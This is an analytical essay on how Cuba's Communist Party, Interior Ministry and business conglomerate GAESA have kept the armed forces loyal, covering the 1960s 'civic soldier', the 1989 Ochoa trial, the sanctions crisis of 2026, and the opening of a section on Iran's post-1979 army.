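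The party's statutes in the FAR banned any discussion of military orders at party meetings. At first a unit's party members could not criticise any part of their commander's performance. Higher party authorities could call him to account for his political work, but only his military superiors could judge his decisions as a commander.

Party officials complained that the ban stopped them from correcting officers' faults, while some officers complained that any criticism of their unit was criticism of themselves. In 1966 Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother and the armed forces minister, offered a compromise. Party members could criticise how a unit worked in general if they did it constructively, but they still could not criticise its commander. His reason was that the armed forces had led the revolution before the party existed.

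Under the 1966 rules, party members in the Cuban army could not question a commander's orders in their party cells. If a battalion commander ordered a night march in heavy rain and three trucks slid into a ditch, party members under his command could discuss whether the drivers had looked after their brakes, but not whether the march had been a good idea. The ban would also cover an order to occupy a road bridge at two in the morning. A soldier who suspected a coup could not raise the order in his cell and would presumably have to warn a senior officer or military counterintelligence. elTOQUE describes the 1966 system as "dual internal control", with counterintelligence officers working alongside the political side.

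LeoGrande takes these rules mainly from articles that Raúl Castro and José Causse, the head of the Political Directorate, published in 1965 and 1966. Both men had reasons to present the party and the officers as partners, so the articles are better evidence for what the rules were than for how they worked in practice. Raúl's admission that the two sides had quarrelled is more convincing because it contradicted that account.

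### Whom the political sections answer to

A political section belonged to both the party and the military command. Formally, the party directed the FAR through a military commission under its Central Committee. But in 1965 all three members of that commission were active officers (Raúl, one of his vice-ministers, and the interior minister), so the party's supervisors of the army were largely the people who ran it.

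Fidel was both commander-in-chief and first secretary of the party, and Raúl was second secretary. The political apparatus told party members in the FAR to treat military orders as party directives, so in theory the two could never conflict. LeoGrande calls this lack of a clear boundary between party and army "fusion", and he thinks the military side dominated.

The army was also heavily represented in the party's leadership. Officers held 56 per cent of the seats on the 1965 Central Committee. In the Soviet Union, their share averaged 9.3 per cent between 1952 and 1961. Even in China, where guerrillas had also won the revolution, it was 22.9 per cent at the last congress before the Cultural Revolution.

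Separate commissions reviewed party admissions and punishments and had the final say on members' conduct. They could presumably discipline an officer as a party member, but they had no power over how he led his troops.

The party became more independent in the 1970s. By 1976 Calixto García, who had no operational job in the FAR, headed the Central Committee's military department, and the party's programme called for stronger party organisations in the armed forces. LeoGrande was cautious about both changes. He suspected that the Political Bureau, the party's top body, settled military policy directly with the ministers, who were members, and left party work to the department.

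### The civic soldier

The political scientist Jorge Domínguez called the men at the centre of this system "civic soldiers", meaning officers who are also party members and administrators. *From Fidelismo to Raulismo* quotes his description of them as "equally at home in military, bureaucratic, and party affairs".

They were most prominent between 1968 and 1970, when Castro tried to produce ten million tons of sugar in a single harvest. Officers moved into civilian ministries, and about 100,000 troops worked in agriculture, cutting a fifth of the crop. In a 1968 experiment in Oriente province, the regime organised farm workers into battalions. Party officials, many of them also officers, commanded these battalions, with reserve officers as their deputies. This almost reversed the Soviet single-command system, in which the military officer commanded and the party's representative assisted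 him. The harvest reached a record 8.5 million tons, but it missed the target and badly damaged the rest of the economy.

A commissar is useful to a suspicious ruler because his career and superiors are separate from the commander's. Unlike the tsar's former officers in the Red Army, Castro's senior commanders had fought for the revolution, and most had nothing to gain from Batista's return. A civic soldier could give a political lecture or run a sugar mill, but he was poorly placed to inform on his colleagues because he had the same superiors and often the same memories of the war.

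After the failed harvest, Castro's government separated military from civilian work. Officers who had left the armed forces and Interior Ministry did not receive the new ranks of 1973, and their share of the Central Committee fell to 29.8 per cent in 1975. LeoGrande thought, prematurely, that the civic soldier was disappearing. In *The Party and the Army*, a later article for World Politics Review written while Raúl was president, he counted eight ministries headed by career officers, three of them still on active duty. He explains that Raúl promoted people he knew from his 47 years as armed forces minister.

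### If officers run the party, who checks the officers?

Party cells can do little to check the army, because they are full of officers and are forbidden to discuss commands. In the 1970s, LeoGrande thought the army's loyalty came instead from its leaders' personal ties to Fidel and Raúl Castro, who had led them in the guerrilla war.

If so, the brothers might have had rival followings. Other writers had suggested that Raúl's men controlled the armed forces, so LeoGrande followed the careers of 49 former Rebel Army officers who still held leading posts. Of the 20 who had fought under Fidel, 40 per cent were still in the armed forces, compared with 45 per cent of the 29 who had fought under Raúl. The top military posts were also evenly divided between the two groups and had been for a decade. This is good evidence that neither brother had filled the high command with his own men, although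 a list of jobs can't show whom an officer would have obeyed in a crisis. The comparison also leaves out officers too young to have fought in the war. LeoGrande expected their rise to cause arguments about how far the party should interfere in military work.

Another explanation stresses shared origins more than personal loyalty. In *The Party in Uniform*, Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982) proposed a general theory of relations between communist parties and their armies. As *From Fidelismo to Raulismo* summarises it, the party and army have less conflict in regimes that win power through guerrilla war because the same people lead both.

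Shared origins did not prevent the most serious split in the Rebel Army. In October 1959 Huber Matos, the commander in Camagüey province and an opponent of communism, resigned with fourteen other officers when Raúl became minister. Fidel went to Camagüey and arrested Matos himself. The army had no party organisation at the time, so the affair supports the view that Fidel's authority mattered more than any institution. China's experience also weakens the case for shared origins. Its generals and party leaders had fought the same guerrilla war, but China still built an army party organisation independent of the commanders.

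Besides relying on affection, Castro created a militia in October 1959, partly as a counterweight to the army, and the Interior Ministry later served as a rival armed service, according to *From Fidelismo to Raulismo*. The essay also argues that fusion broke down once officers had trained in the Soviet Union and won prestige in African wars. By the 1980s the Castros doubted the officers' loyalty and expanded counterintelligence and party work in the ranks. The Political Directorate reported to the Central Committee on officers' "revolutionary commitment". This was much closer to a commissar's job than anything LeoGrande found in the 1960s. Officers' share of the Central Committee fell to 12.5 per cent by 1991.

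According to the essay, the trial and execution of General Arnaldo Ochoa in 1989 proved that fusion could not explain the army's long-term loyalty. In World Politics Review, LeoGrande writes that there has been no major split in the armed forces since 1959, even in Ochoa's case. He concludes that the army accepts the party's authority and has a large say in the party's decisions.

In *Cuban Military Culture*, a Florida International University assessment from February 2026, Fonseca describes relations between soldiers and civilians as "institutional fusion rather than civilian control". He argues that the army helps choose and sustain the country's leaders instead of answering to them. If he is right, nobody outside the army can reliably check its senior officers.

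This is possible, but the assessment is a short policy memo and gives no example of the generals choosing a leader or overruling the party. Its main evidence is that officers hold top political posts, which fits LeoGrande's view equally well. The fusion of party and army also makes the claim hard to test, because a general on the Political Bureau can both obey the party and help set its policy. A succession in which the generals and the party's civilians backed different candidates would show who had final authority, but neither Fonseca nor LeoGrande describes one.

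Until at least the 1980s, the chain of command kept most officers in check, and the Castro brothers did the same for those at the top. This arrangement depended heavily on the two brothers and gave them little warning from below if a commander they trusted became disloyal.

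## What did the Ochoa affair change in Cuba?

The Ochoa affair gave Cuba's army control of the Interior Ministry (MININT), the country's other main armed service, which ran the police, internal security and the intelligence services. Until the summer of 1989, MININT was largely separate from the armed forces (FAR) and had its own troops and trading companies. By September, a firing squad had shot Ochoa, who was one of Cuba's most decorated generals. The interior minister was in prison, and an army general had replaced him.

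General Arnaldo Ochoa joined Fidel Castro's guerrillas as a teenager. He later fought in Venezuela, led Cuban forces in Ethiopia and advised the army of Nicaragua's Sandinista government. In 1984 he became one of only five commanders named Hero of the Republic. He took charge of the military mission in Angola in November 1987, as Cuba prepared to reinforce it against a South African offensive. When he came home in January 1989, Fidel and Raúl Castro approved him as the next commander of the Western Army, which defends Havana.

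The main suspect in MININT was Colonel Antonio "Tony" de la Guardia. He ran MC, a secret department that smuggled American medical and computer equipment past the US trade embargo. His twin brother Patricio, a brigadier general, headed Cuban intelligence in Angola while Ochoa commanded there.

### The summer of 1989

Most of the dates below come from Julia Preston's 1989 article in The New York Review of Books, the fullest account from the time. CubaNet's *Causa número uno* gives the date of the first announcement.

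| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Raúl Castro and two other senior officers confront Ochoa in private for three hours |
| 12 June | Arrest of Ochoa, Tony de la Guardia and others |
| 14 June | The party newspaper, *Granma*, announces that Ochoa is under investigation for corruption |
| 15 June | Raúl Castro denounces Ochoa in a speech to officers of the Western Army |
| 25–26 June | An honour court of 47 generals and admirals hears Ochoa confess, then expels him from the armed forces |
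| 29 June | Fidel Castro dismisses the interior minister, José Abrantes, and appoints General Abelardo Colomé |
| 30 June–7 July | A special military court tries Ochoa and 13 others; it sentences four to death and ten to prison |
| 9 July | The Council of State, which Fidel Castro chairs, upholds the death sentences |
| 13 July | A firing squad shoots Ochoa, Tony de la Guardia and an aide of each |
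| 31 July | Arrest of Abrantes and four other senior MININT officers |
| 1 September | Abrantes receives 20 years for corruption and neglect of duty |

The first announcement in the Ochoa case mentioned only corruption, and the drug charge followed a few days later (Letras Libres, 2016).

### What the trials can and cannot show

State television broadcast more than 23 hours of the proceedings, after a two-day delay for editing. In his speech to the Council of State, published as *Texto íntegro de la intervención del presidente cubano Fidel Castro Ruz* (1989), Castro admitted that the government had withheld some material. This material concerned private morals and mistakes Ochoa had made abroad that could have embarrassed Cuba diplomatically.

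Castro also said that he had had "quite a few contacts" with the prosecutor and some with the court, but had not influenced the judges. As proof, he said they had imposed fewer death sentences than the prosecutor wanted. The prosecutor had asked for seven, according to Amnesty International's *Cuba* (1989). But Castro had spent more than 150 hours on the case at the armed forces ministry, and Raúl, who commanded everyone on the honour court, had opened its session by demanding "exemplary punishment". Military judges would probably have known what the brothers wanted without being told.

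The defendants had little chance to dispute the charges. All 14 accepted full responsibility, and Ochoa's military lawyer asked him only five short questions. Nobody outside the investigation knows what pressure or promises led to the confessions.

The trials are still good evidence that Tony de la Guardia's group smuggled drugs. Preston argues that at least two dozen defendants and witnesses agreed on too many small details, in too short a time, to have been following a script. There was also independent evidence from Miami, where a Cuban-American smuggler, Reinaldo Ruiz, and his son pleaded guilty in March 1989 to moving Colombian cocaine through Cuba. The trials are much weaker evidence about Ochoa, and weakest on who had authorised the smuggling, because defendants who hoped to live had a strong reason to protect the Castros.

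### Why did the Castros destroy Ochoa?

The official explanation, drug trafficking, fits de la Guardia well. The government said his group had arranged for six tons of cocaine to cross Cuba in two years and had earned $3.4 million. Investigators reported finding 156 kilograms of cocaine and $1.1 million in cash in or near the homes of six members.

The drug case against Ochoa was weaker. He admitted sending his aide, Captain Jorge Martínez, to Colombia in May 1988 to meet Pablo Escobar, a leader of the Medellín cartel, and hoping for "really big business". Martínez said Escobar mainly wanted anti-aircraft missiles and a refuge in Cuba. Castro conceded that Ochoa never completed a drug shipment, but said Ochoa had taken $50,000 from the proceeds of one of de la Guardia's shipments.

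Castro also accused Ochoa of stealing from Nicaragua's army, which had paid him $161,000 for weapons that never arrived. About $116,000 of it ended up in a Panamanian bank account in Martínez's name. But Ochoa later sent Nicaragua other arms from Angola, and Castro told the Council these were worth at least as much as the money. He also said the account did not yet contain drug money. Preston thinks the Colombian scheme could have justified a prosecution, but not a summary execution.

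A second explanation is that the Castros wanted to protect themselves from a scandal. The Ruizes' first shipment landed at a Cuban military airbase with an air force escort, and the Cuban coast guard guided the speedboats that took the cocaine on towards Florida. Almost everyone implicated said they thought the country's leaders had approved the work as a way to earn dollars. De la Guardia testified that he had paid $1.3 million into ministry accounts in 1989 alone. American drug-enforcement officials believed that Castro exposed the ring to clear his own government once the Miami case had made it impossible to ignore. Ruiz, who was cooperating with prosecutors in return for a shorter sentence, claimed that Raúl was at the airbase when the first flight arrived.

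Fear of scandal is a good explanation for de la Guardia's arrest but a less convincing one for Ochoa's, because the flights that had come to light in Miami were de la Guardia's.

The timing of Ochoa's arrest suggests that his popularity and his next post were behind it. He was due to take command of the troops around Havana on 14 June, two days after he was arrested. According to the Castros, he had also asked to command the region's navy and air force, and had been giving presents to his future officers to create "debts of gratitude". They also said they had feared he would defect. The Castros had Ochoa shot, which makes their account suspect, but these claims did little to prove the criminal charges, so they had less reason to invent them. There is no solid evidence that Ochoa planned a coup or moved any troops.

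The punishment also suggests that the Castros saw Ochoa as more than a thief. According to *From Fidelismo to Raulismo*, officials accused of worse offences, including plots to kill Fidel, had received lighter punishments. The Castros usually dismissed potential rivals and confined them to their homes, which Cubans called the "pajama game". The essay argues that the brothers feared Ochoa could lead discontented officers, many of whom had served in Angola.

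The last explanation is that the Castros feared Soviet-style reform. Fidel Castro had publicly rejected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Castro Rejects Soviet-Style Reform in Cuba* reported. Ochoa had studied at a Soviet military academy, and some specialists guessed that he had sided with Soviet advisers against Castro in Angola. In his June speech Raúl invited officers who disliked Cuban socialism to leave for Hungary or Poland, and in August the government banned two Soviet publications. These actions are good evidence of the Castros' fear, but Preston found no sign in the trials that Ochoa had a reform programme.

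Most likely, the drug investigation gave the Castros a reason to act against Ochoa, and they had to do so before he took command of the Western Army. They could tolerate his complaints about orders while he was in Angola, but not once he commanded the capital's garrison.

### Who was watching Ochoa?

The party's political sections in the army are not known to have helped detect Ochoa. Castro said he ordered counterintelligence in April 1989 to investigate reports of drug dealing, after details of Ruiz's confession had spread in Miami and friends of Cuba in Colombia had warned him. By early June its agents were following de la Guardia's assistant. Castro claimed they linked Ochoa to drugs only after his arrest, when they found a card from a Medellín hotel in Martínez's house. It is unclear whether these agents belonged to the army or to MININT.

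A political officer in Angola would have had much to report about Ochoa. His quartermasters traded Cuban sugar on the black market, and he kept a bottle in his desk that they gradually filled with 136 tiny diamonds. Some colleagues said party activities had begun to bore him. Ochoa's men regarded the trading as part of their orders, and the captain who bought the diamonds told the court it was his regular job. The ban on discussing orders at party meetings therefore probably covered the trading, though someone may have reported all this in secret.

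In an October 1988 cable, Castro told Ochoa and the southern front's commander, General Leopoldo Cintra Frías, that political work should improve the troops' readiness for combat and prepare them for a deadlock in the peace talks. He was asking the commanders themselves to use political work, so he probably did not intend it as a way to check on them.

Castro supervised Ochoa himself, sending him more than a hundred messages and complaining that he reported too little. He also put Cintra Frías in charge of the south, where most of the fighting was, and set up a direct coded link to his headquarters. Castro said he had kept Ochoa as head of the mission to avoid humiliating him. This arrangement gave Havana a second source on the war, but apparently did not uncover Ochoa's diamond dealing.

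MININT also had a senior officer close to Ochoa, Patricio de la Guardia. He was well placed to warn Havana about the general's business, but the court sentenced him to 30 years in prison for taking part in it. The army also had a chance to notice MININT's misconduct, because its own air force escorted the first drug flight. The two services were separate in 1989, but neither is known to have exposed the other.

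### How the army took over

The takeover began before the court-martial, with the appointment of Colomé, a career army officer, as interior minister. An earlier *Cuban Military Culture*, which Fonseca wrote with Frank Mora and Brian Latell in 2016, describes him as Raúl's right-hand man since the late 1950s. MININT's officers now had a minister who owed his career to Raúl, the head of the armed forces ministry.

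The government then removed MININT's old leadership. Besides Abrantes and the four officers tried with him, ten other senior officials lost their jobs. Fonseca and his co-authors write that the regime imprisoned hundreds of people, and that Abrantes later died in prison in suspicious circumstances. The government also closed the ministry's chain of import-export companies, so the ministry lost a source of money that the army did not control. The Castros filled the top posts with trusted FAR officers.

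*From Fidelismo to Raulismo* reports that they also purged the army of officers close to Ochoa, particularly men who had served with him in Angola and were about to join the Western Army. Colomé's officers therefore came from an army that had just been screened for loyalty.

The two ministries stayed separate on paper, but the US government's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1989* described MININT as "under de facto control" of the FAR. Mora has called it the FAR's "fifth army", after the three regional armies and the Youth Labour Army. RESDAL's *A Comparative Atlas of Defence in Latin America and Caribbean* (2010) still showed two ministries, with border guards and special operations troops under MININT. Keeping MININT spared the army from having to build a new police and intelligence service, and a later leader could make MININT independent again by replacing its leaders.

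The Castros may have wanted this outcome from the start. *From Fidelismo to Raulismo* calls MININT Raúl's "historical nemesis" and quotes the political scientist Enrique Baloyra, who thought the government used Ochoa to bring down the ministry's leaders and put it under Raúl. Abrantes lost his job before the court convicted anyone, and the government never produced evidence tying him to Ochoa or the drug ring. But any ruler might dismiss a minister whose department had been smuggling cocaine for two years, so the dismissal alone does not prove that the Castros planned the takeover.

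### One hierarchy instead of two

The merger left Cuba with no armed institution that could rival the army. Before 1989 the interior minister controlled police, elite troops, spies and foreign currency, and an ambitious one could have bargained with the army in a crisis or joined one of its factions. After the merger, the minister was one of Raúl's own generals. This must have helped when Fidel handed power to Raúl in 2006, because nobody outside Raúl's circle commanded a force that could have challenged the handover.

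If De Bruin is right about counterbalancing, the merger also removed some of Cuba's protection against a coup. If a battalion commander near Havana sent his men to seize a bridge on his own initiative, MININT could still detect him and the police could still block the road. But if the armed forces minister himself gave the order, an interior minister who had spent his career under him would be more likely to go along than an independent one, who might refuse to cooperate and warn the head of state.

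The FAR's control of MININT posed little risk to Fidel in 1989, because the armed forces minister was his brother and chosen successor. The risk is larger for a president without such a tie to the army. *Far Away from the Revolution* (Ramos Guzman, 2011) argues that control of MININT increased the FAR's political power by giving it authority over the means of coercion, lines of communication and local officials. If a civilian president came to suspect his generals, he would have to rely on a security service that they had staffed.

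The best argument for the merger is that MININT had failed to keep watch on the army. A separate security service is of little use if its man in Angola is in business with the general, and it can be dangerous if it runs its own smuggling ring. But the Castros could have dealt with the corruption and kept the two services apart by purging MININT and putting a party official, or a policeman from outside the ring, in charge. Their choice of Colomé suggests that they trusted Raúl's network more than they valued a balance between the services.

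Cuba's later stability can't show that they were right. Fonseca and his co-authors know of no coup plot or barracks revolt under either system of supervision, and the purge frightened officers at the same time as the merger changed who supervised them. Cubaencuentro treats the 1989 trials as an early warning to military chiefs, and an officer who remembered Ochoa might have stayed obedient whoever ran MININT.

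By 2016 Raúl's only son, Colonel Alejandro Castro Espín, worked in the Interior Ministry and coordinated policy between the armed forces and the security organs. He could tell his father things that a general might leave out, but he depended on his father's protection. One person who knew him well said that many in the military hated him.

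## Do business interests keep Cuba's officers loyal?

The generals who took over the Interior Ministry in 1989 later acquired hotels, shops and banks. Most of these businesses belong to GAESA, a holding company owned by the armed forces. Its profits give some senior officers a strong reason to defend the regime. But the army was just as obedient in the early 1990s, when it had to grow its own food, so money is unlikely to be the main source of its loyalty.

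### Beans before cannons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Cuba lost its patron and largest trading partner. Imports of oil and raw materials fell steeply, and the economy shrank. Fidel Castro called the crisis a "special period in time of peace", and those years became known as the Special Period.

Moscow had supplied nearly all the armed forces' equipment and training almost free, in aid worth about $1 billion a year. According to Fonseca and his co-authors, the military budget fell by half between 1988 and 1992, and troop numbers fell by nearly two-thirds. Crews stripped some vehicles and aircraft for parts to keep others running. Raúl Castro, then the armed forces minister, said that "beans are now more important than cannons". The army largely had to support itself, and soldiers sowed, weeded and harvested crops.

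Tourism brought in dollars that farming could not. Búsqueda's *La empresa militar que administra un “Estado paralelo” en Cuba* describes how the army's coastal properties became hotels and two refitted Russian aircraft carried tourists. Ramos Guzman writes that the government also gave the army control of the sugar industry.

GAESA began as a holding company for military industries. The researcher Arturo López-Levy, quoted in La Tercera's *GAESA, el conglomerado que controlaría la economía cubana*, says Raúl Castro wanted the rest of the economy to stop paying for the army. GAESA later absorbed Gaviota (hotels), TRD Caribe (hard-currency shops), RAFIN (finance) and CIMEX, a trading group that also runs shops. GAESA grew fastest after Castro became president in 2008, and in 2016 it took over a large commercial bank and a company that ran Old Havana's hotels and restaurants.

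### How big is GAESA?

GAESA publishes no accounts. In August 2025, the Miami Herald's *Where is Cuba's money?* reported on 22 leaked financial statements from March and August 2024, which did not cover CIMEX. The newspaper concluded that the other companies had $14.5 billion in the bank in March 2024.

The economist Emily Morris disputes this in Belly of the Beast's *Is Cuba's Military Really Holding Billions Overseas?* (2025), an interview with an outlet that opposes American sanctions. The one statement the newspaper printed gives its currency as pesos in the heading, and has a column marked USD, another marked CUP (Cuban pesos), and a third that adds the two. Morris thinks the "USD" column shows dollar holdings already converted into pesos, probably at the official rate of 24 to the dollar. If so, the true dollar amounts are one twenty-fourth of those printed. The last three peso-based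 figures below come from applying her method to the newspaper's numbers.

| Item, without CIMEX | If the column is in dollars | If the column is in pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Current assets, March 2024 | $17.9 billion | $746 million |
| Bank deposits, March 2024 | $14.5 billion | $603 million |
| Bank deposits, August 2024 | $9.3 billion | about $390 million |
| Gaviota's deposits, March 2024 | $8.5 billion | about $350 million |
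| Fall in Gaviota's deposits by August | $5.8 billion | about $240 million |

The Miami Herald had also noticed the odd addition, but interpreted it as a way of hiding GAESA's real dollar wealth. Its reporter had all 22 statements, while Morris had seen only a blurry picture of one. The newspaper also had a presentation for CIMEX's managers reporting revenue of $3.4 billion as of March 2024, though that figure may follow the same convention.

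The fall in Gaviota's deposits is a reason to take Morris seriously. 14ymedio's *Gaesa acumula 14.500 millones de dólares* reports that 1.81 million foreigners visited Cuba in 2025, 17.8 per cent fewer than in 2024, which implies about 2.2 million that year. A loss of $5.8 billion in five months would be more than $2,600 for each of those 2.2 million visitors. Poor hotel business can't explain a loss that large, so either Gaviota moved most of the money elsewhere, as the newspaper thinks possible, or the amounts are in pesos.

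The dispute also affects estimates of GAESA's share of the economy. *GAESA, the Invisible Elephant in Cuba's Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Vidal, 2025) puts the group's gross profits at about 37 per cent of Cuba's output. Vidal treats the disputed column as dollars and converts it at 24 pesos to the dollar, so his estimate would be far too high if Morris is right. *Economic Power of Cuba's Military and GAESA* (Flores, 2026) cites another economist, Emilio Morales, who says the military controls more than 70 per cent of the economy. A safer claim is that GAESA dominates the businesses that earn foreign currency. Gaviota alone handles 55 per cent of the country's hotel rooms.

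### Who benefits?

The people who run the companies benefit most. General Luis Alberto Rodríguez López-Calleja, Raúl's former son-in-law, led GAESA until he died in 2022 and sat on the party's Political Bureau. Manuel Marrero, a former head of Gaviota, became prime minister. Fonseca and his co-authors also mention an unnamed colonel who reportedly owns a penthouse in a fashionable part of Havana, but they found little hard evidence of widespread corruption.

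Morris argues that if officials were stealing billions, Cuba should have a sizeable class of very rich officials, and it doesn't. This is a fair point against the larger claims about theft, though a small group could still be living very well.

Ordinary officers get less. In 2014 the New York Times described a gated complex with hundreds of comfortable flats, which Fonseca and his co-authors see as an attempt to keep middle-ranking officers content. In *A Transition Without Negotiation With the Military Would Be Very Difficult* (García Aguilera, 2026), the political scientists Laura Tedesco and Rut Diamint say that members of the armed forces have fewer privileges than people connected to the military's companies. Vidal writes that most of GAESA's staff earn pesos, and the average state wage in 2024 was worth about $16 a month. None of these accounts describes conscripts sharing in the profits.

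The gap can cause resentment. Frank Mora, one of Fonseca's co-authors, wrote in 2004 of "rancor, suspicion, and jealousy" between desk officers and field commanders. The 2016 report nevertheless found no sign that business had damaged the army's cohesion.

### What an officer stands to lose

An officer with a good job in a military company loses his income and position if the regime falls, so he has a reason to defend the regime. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the job raises his benefit from the existing order, which makes a coup less attractive.

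Suppose, using invented figures, that a general who manages hotels gets the equivalent of $3,000 a month in pay and perks, while a colonel who commands a tank brigade near Havana gets $60 and a flat. The general would lose far more if a new government dismissed them both. But the colonel has the tanks, and GAESA has given him little reason not to use them against the current government, especially if he wants the general's job.

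The regime can narrow this gap by offering commanders business jobs after they retire. Retired officers do work in the military's companies, so a 45-year-old colonel who expects to manage a hotel at 60 has a reason to stay loyal. This is cheaper than paying him more now, but it works only if he believes that the regime will last and that there will be enough jobs. He might reasonably doubt that there will be enough jobs, since average hotel occupancy was 18.9 per cent in 2025.

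The general's loyalty also depends on what he could keep under a successor government. If he could keep the hotels, his business income would give him no reason to fight for the old regime. A study by the think tank CubaxCuba, which Flores summarises, cites Chile, where the army negotiated its exit from power and kept privileges for years. Tedesco and Diamint think a transition in Cuba would be very difficult without talks with the military. An opposition would therefore weaken the loyalty of GAESA's officers if it offered them shares, and strengthen it if it promised to prosecute them all.

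### The protests of 1994 and 2021

On 5 August 1994, during the worst years of the Special Period, crowds gathered on Havana's seafront and threw stones at the police. Police and government supporters, including construction workers, broke up the protest, and the regular army did not have to fire on anyone. Fidel Castro went to the seafront himself. He soon let Cubans leave by raft, and more than 30,000 did.

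On 11 July 2021, Cubans protested in dozens of towns over shortages, blackouts and the lack of political freedom. President Miguel Díaz-Canel called the government's supporters into the streets. The police and the Interior Ministry's special troops carried out most of the repression, alongside civilians with sticks. Commanders reportedly sent out conscripts in civilian clothes, but again no army unit had to decide whether to shoot at a crowd.

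The army had few businesses when protests broke out in 1994 and a great many when they did in 2021. It obeyed both times, so these cases give no sign that wealth changed its behaviour. Neither protest tested its obedience very hard, though, because the government had other forces to send. Fonseca and his co-authors name only one major case in which the army used lethal force against Cuban civilians, the brutal campaign against rebels in the Escambray mountains in the 1960s, long before GAESA existed.

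### The crisis of 2026

American pressure has since reduced what GAESA can offer its officers. The United States began blocking oil supplies to Cuba early in 2026. In May it imposed sanctions on GAESA and its chief, Brigadier General Ania Guillermina Lastres, and gave foreign companies about a month to end their business with the group. *Informan que GAESA traspasa varias de sus empresas*, an article from the US government-funded outlet Martí Noticias, reports that two of the world's largest shipping lines suspended deliveries in mid-May.

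In June, GAESA began shedding companies so that their foreign partners could avoid sanctions, according to AFP's *Conglomerado militar cubano reestructura empresas en medio de sanciones de Washington* (2026). The company that ran the container terminal at Mariel, Cuba's main commercial port, sold its assets to a firm under the Transport Ministry. In Infobae's *Estados Unidos estrecha el cerco energético sobre GAESA* (2026), Morales claims that the military uses small private firms as intermediaries to get round the sanctions. The claim is plausible because the 2024 accounts listed small and medium-sized enterprises among GAESA's companies.

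If the sales are genuine, the officers who ran those businesses have less reason to stay loyal to the regime. If the sales are only on paper, officers are learning to hold property under other names, which would also help them keep it under a new government. The economist Mauricio de Miranda asked in 2025 what would stop someone from plundering GAESA's money during a change of system, and the transfers make his question more urgent.

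Exiles and US officials have asked the officers to change sides. Diario de Cuba's *Militares exiliados llaman a sus compañeros en Cuba a ser 'dignos mambises'* (2026) reports that in July, exiles led by the retired general Rafael del Pino called on serving generals and colonels to take power "together with the people". In October the head of US Southern Command, General Francis Donovan, urged Cubans to act, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the CIA invited them to work discreetly with the agency. Donovan had met General Roberto Legrá and other senior Cuban officers at the edge of the Guantánamo base in May. Martí Noticias' *Ahora es el momento* (2026) reports that both sides agreed to keep talking. Legrá was probably there on his government's orders, so the meeting is not evidence of disloyalty.

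In public, the high command has stayed with the government. Armed forces minister Álvaro López Miera appeared beside Díaz-Canel at a ceremony for the Western Army in June, according to *Military Leadership Rallies Behind Díaz-Canel in Strategic Havana Event* (Vasquez, 2026). In early November the army rehearsed resistance to an American attack in a national exercise, Moncada 2026. 14ymedio's *Cuba se prepara para la guerra con generales envejecidos* (2026) found that some provinces also practised dealing with social demands, vandalism and "ungovernability". Special troops' vehicles appeared in the streets during the exercise, according to Diario Las Américas' *Ejercicios militares y una oleada represiva del régimen castrista* (2026). The government evidently expects to use soldiers against unrest, but these drills don't show that the soldiers would obey.

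At the start of December 2026, Díaz-Canel was still president and no serving general had publicly broken with him. In an anniversary message to the armed forces on 2 December, Raúl Castro, aged 95, promised that they would never give up being "the soul of the Revolution" (Prensa Latina, *Raúl Castro envió felicitación a miembros de Fuerzas Armadas de Cuba*, 2026).

The army has stayed publicly loyal through several months of damage to its businesses. This is only modest evidence against the idea that officers obey mainly for the money, because they may expect GAESA to recover, or fear arrest. The American threat may also help the regime, since an officer who seized power now would then have to deal with Washington. Public loyalty also doesn't rule out secret negotiations, because an officer involved in them would still attend ceremonies.

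### Loyalty to whom?

Cuba's civilian institutions have little control over GAESA. In 2024 the comptroller general, Gladys Bejerano, told a Spanish news agency that she had no authority to audit it, and she soon lost her job. López-Levy says GAESA's secrecy did not begin as a way to evade sanctions, whereas Morris thinks sanctions leave the government little choice but to keep it secret. Either way, the army's companies can hide money from the state they are supposed to support.

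But GAESA has not been independent of Raúl Castro, who expanded it and had a relative run it for years. Lastres has no known family tie to him. 14ymedio (2026) quotes Ricardo Zúñiga, who advised President Obama on Cuba, as saying that real power lies with a "consortium" of the armed forces' leaders (including GAESA), the Interior Ministry, the Communist Party and some economic officials. If he is right, GAESA's managers already have a share of power, and after Raúl's death they could use it to bargain with whoever comes next.

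Vietnam's party has kept firmer control of its army's companies. In 2007 the party's Central Committee decided that the army should give up its purely commercial businesses, but the army still owns many companies, including Viettel, the country's largest mobile phone operator. This suggests that the generals can protect their assets, though the companies remain under a defence ministry that answers to the party. There is no sign that the generals have used the money to challenge the party.

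North Korea gave trading rights to many separate military units. This made the units compete and gave officers and their overseers a reason to steal together, as may have happened in the Sixth Corps. Officers and overseers who steal may be loyal to the regime because they need its protection, but they are also poor sources of information for the ruler.

The clearest case of independence is Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who moved into construction after the war with Iraq ended in 1988 and later into telecommunications and oil. In May 2004 they shut Tehran's new international airport on its opening day. They called the Turkish-led company hired to run it a security risk, while critics suspected that the Guards wanted the business for themselves. The Guards used force to overrule an elected government on a commercial contract, but they did not defy the Supreme Leader, who appointed their commanders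 and could dismiss them. Their wealth made them more independent of the president but probably gave them more reason to stay loyal to the Supreme Leader, who let them keep it.

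## How did Iran's new rulers purge and vet the old army?

Iran's revolutionaries created the Revolutionary Guards because they did not trust the army they had inherited. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had built the regular armed forces, the Artesh, to depend on him. *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (Schahgaldian, 1987), a RAND study based mainly on interviews with exiles, describes how the service chiefs reported to him separately and could communicate with one another only through him or his staff. The Shah also decided all promotions above colonel and moved generals around before they could form alliances. This made a coup difficult, but it left nobody able to command when he fled in January 1979. On 11 February the army called its troops back to barracks, and the monarchy fell. By July an estimated 250,000 men, about 60 per cent of the force, had deserted.

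### Dissolve the army or watch it?

Two movements wanted to abolish what was left of the old army. The Marxist Fedayin and the Mojahedin, who mixed Marxism with Islam, called for a "people's army" with no ranks, controlled by soldiers' committees. Both had their own fighters, so they stood to gain if the old army disappeared. The pro-Soviet Tudeh party wanted only a drastic purge of the officers. Mehdi Bazargan, head of the provisional government, wanted to keep the army's structure and most of its people.

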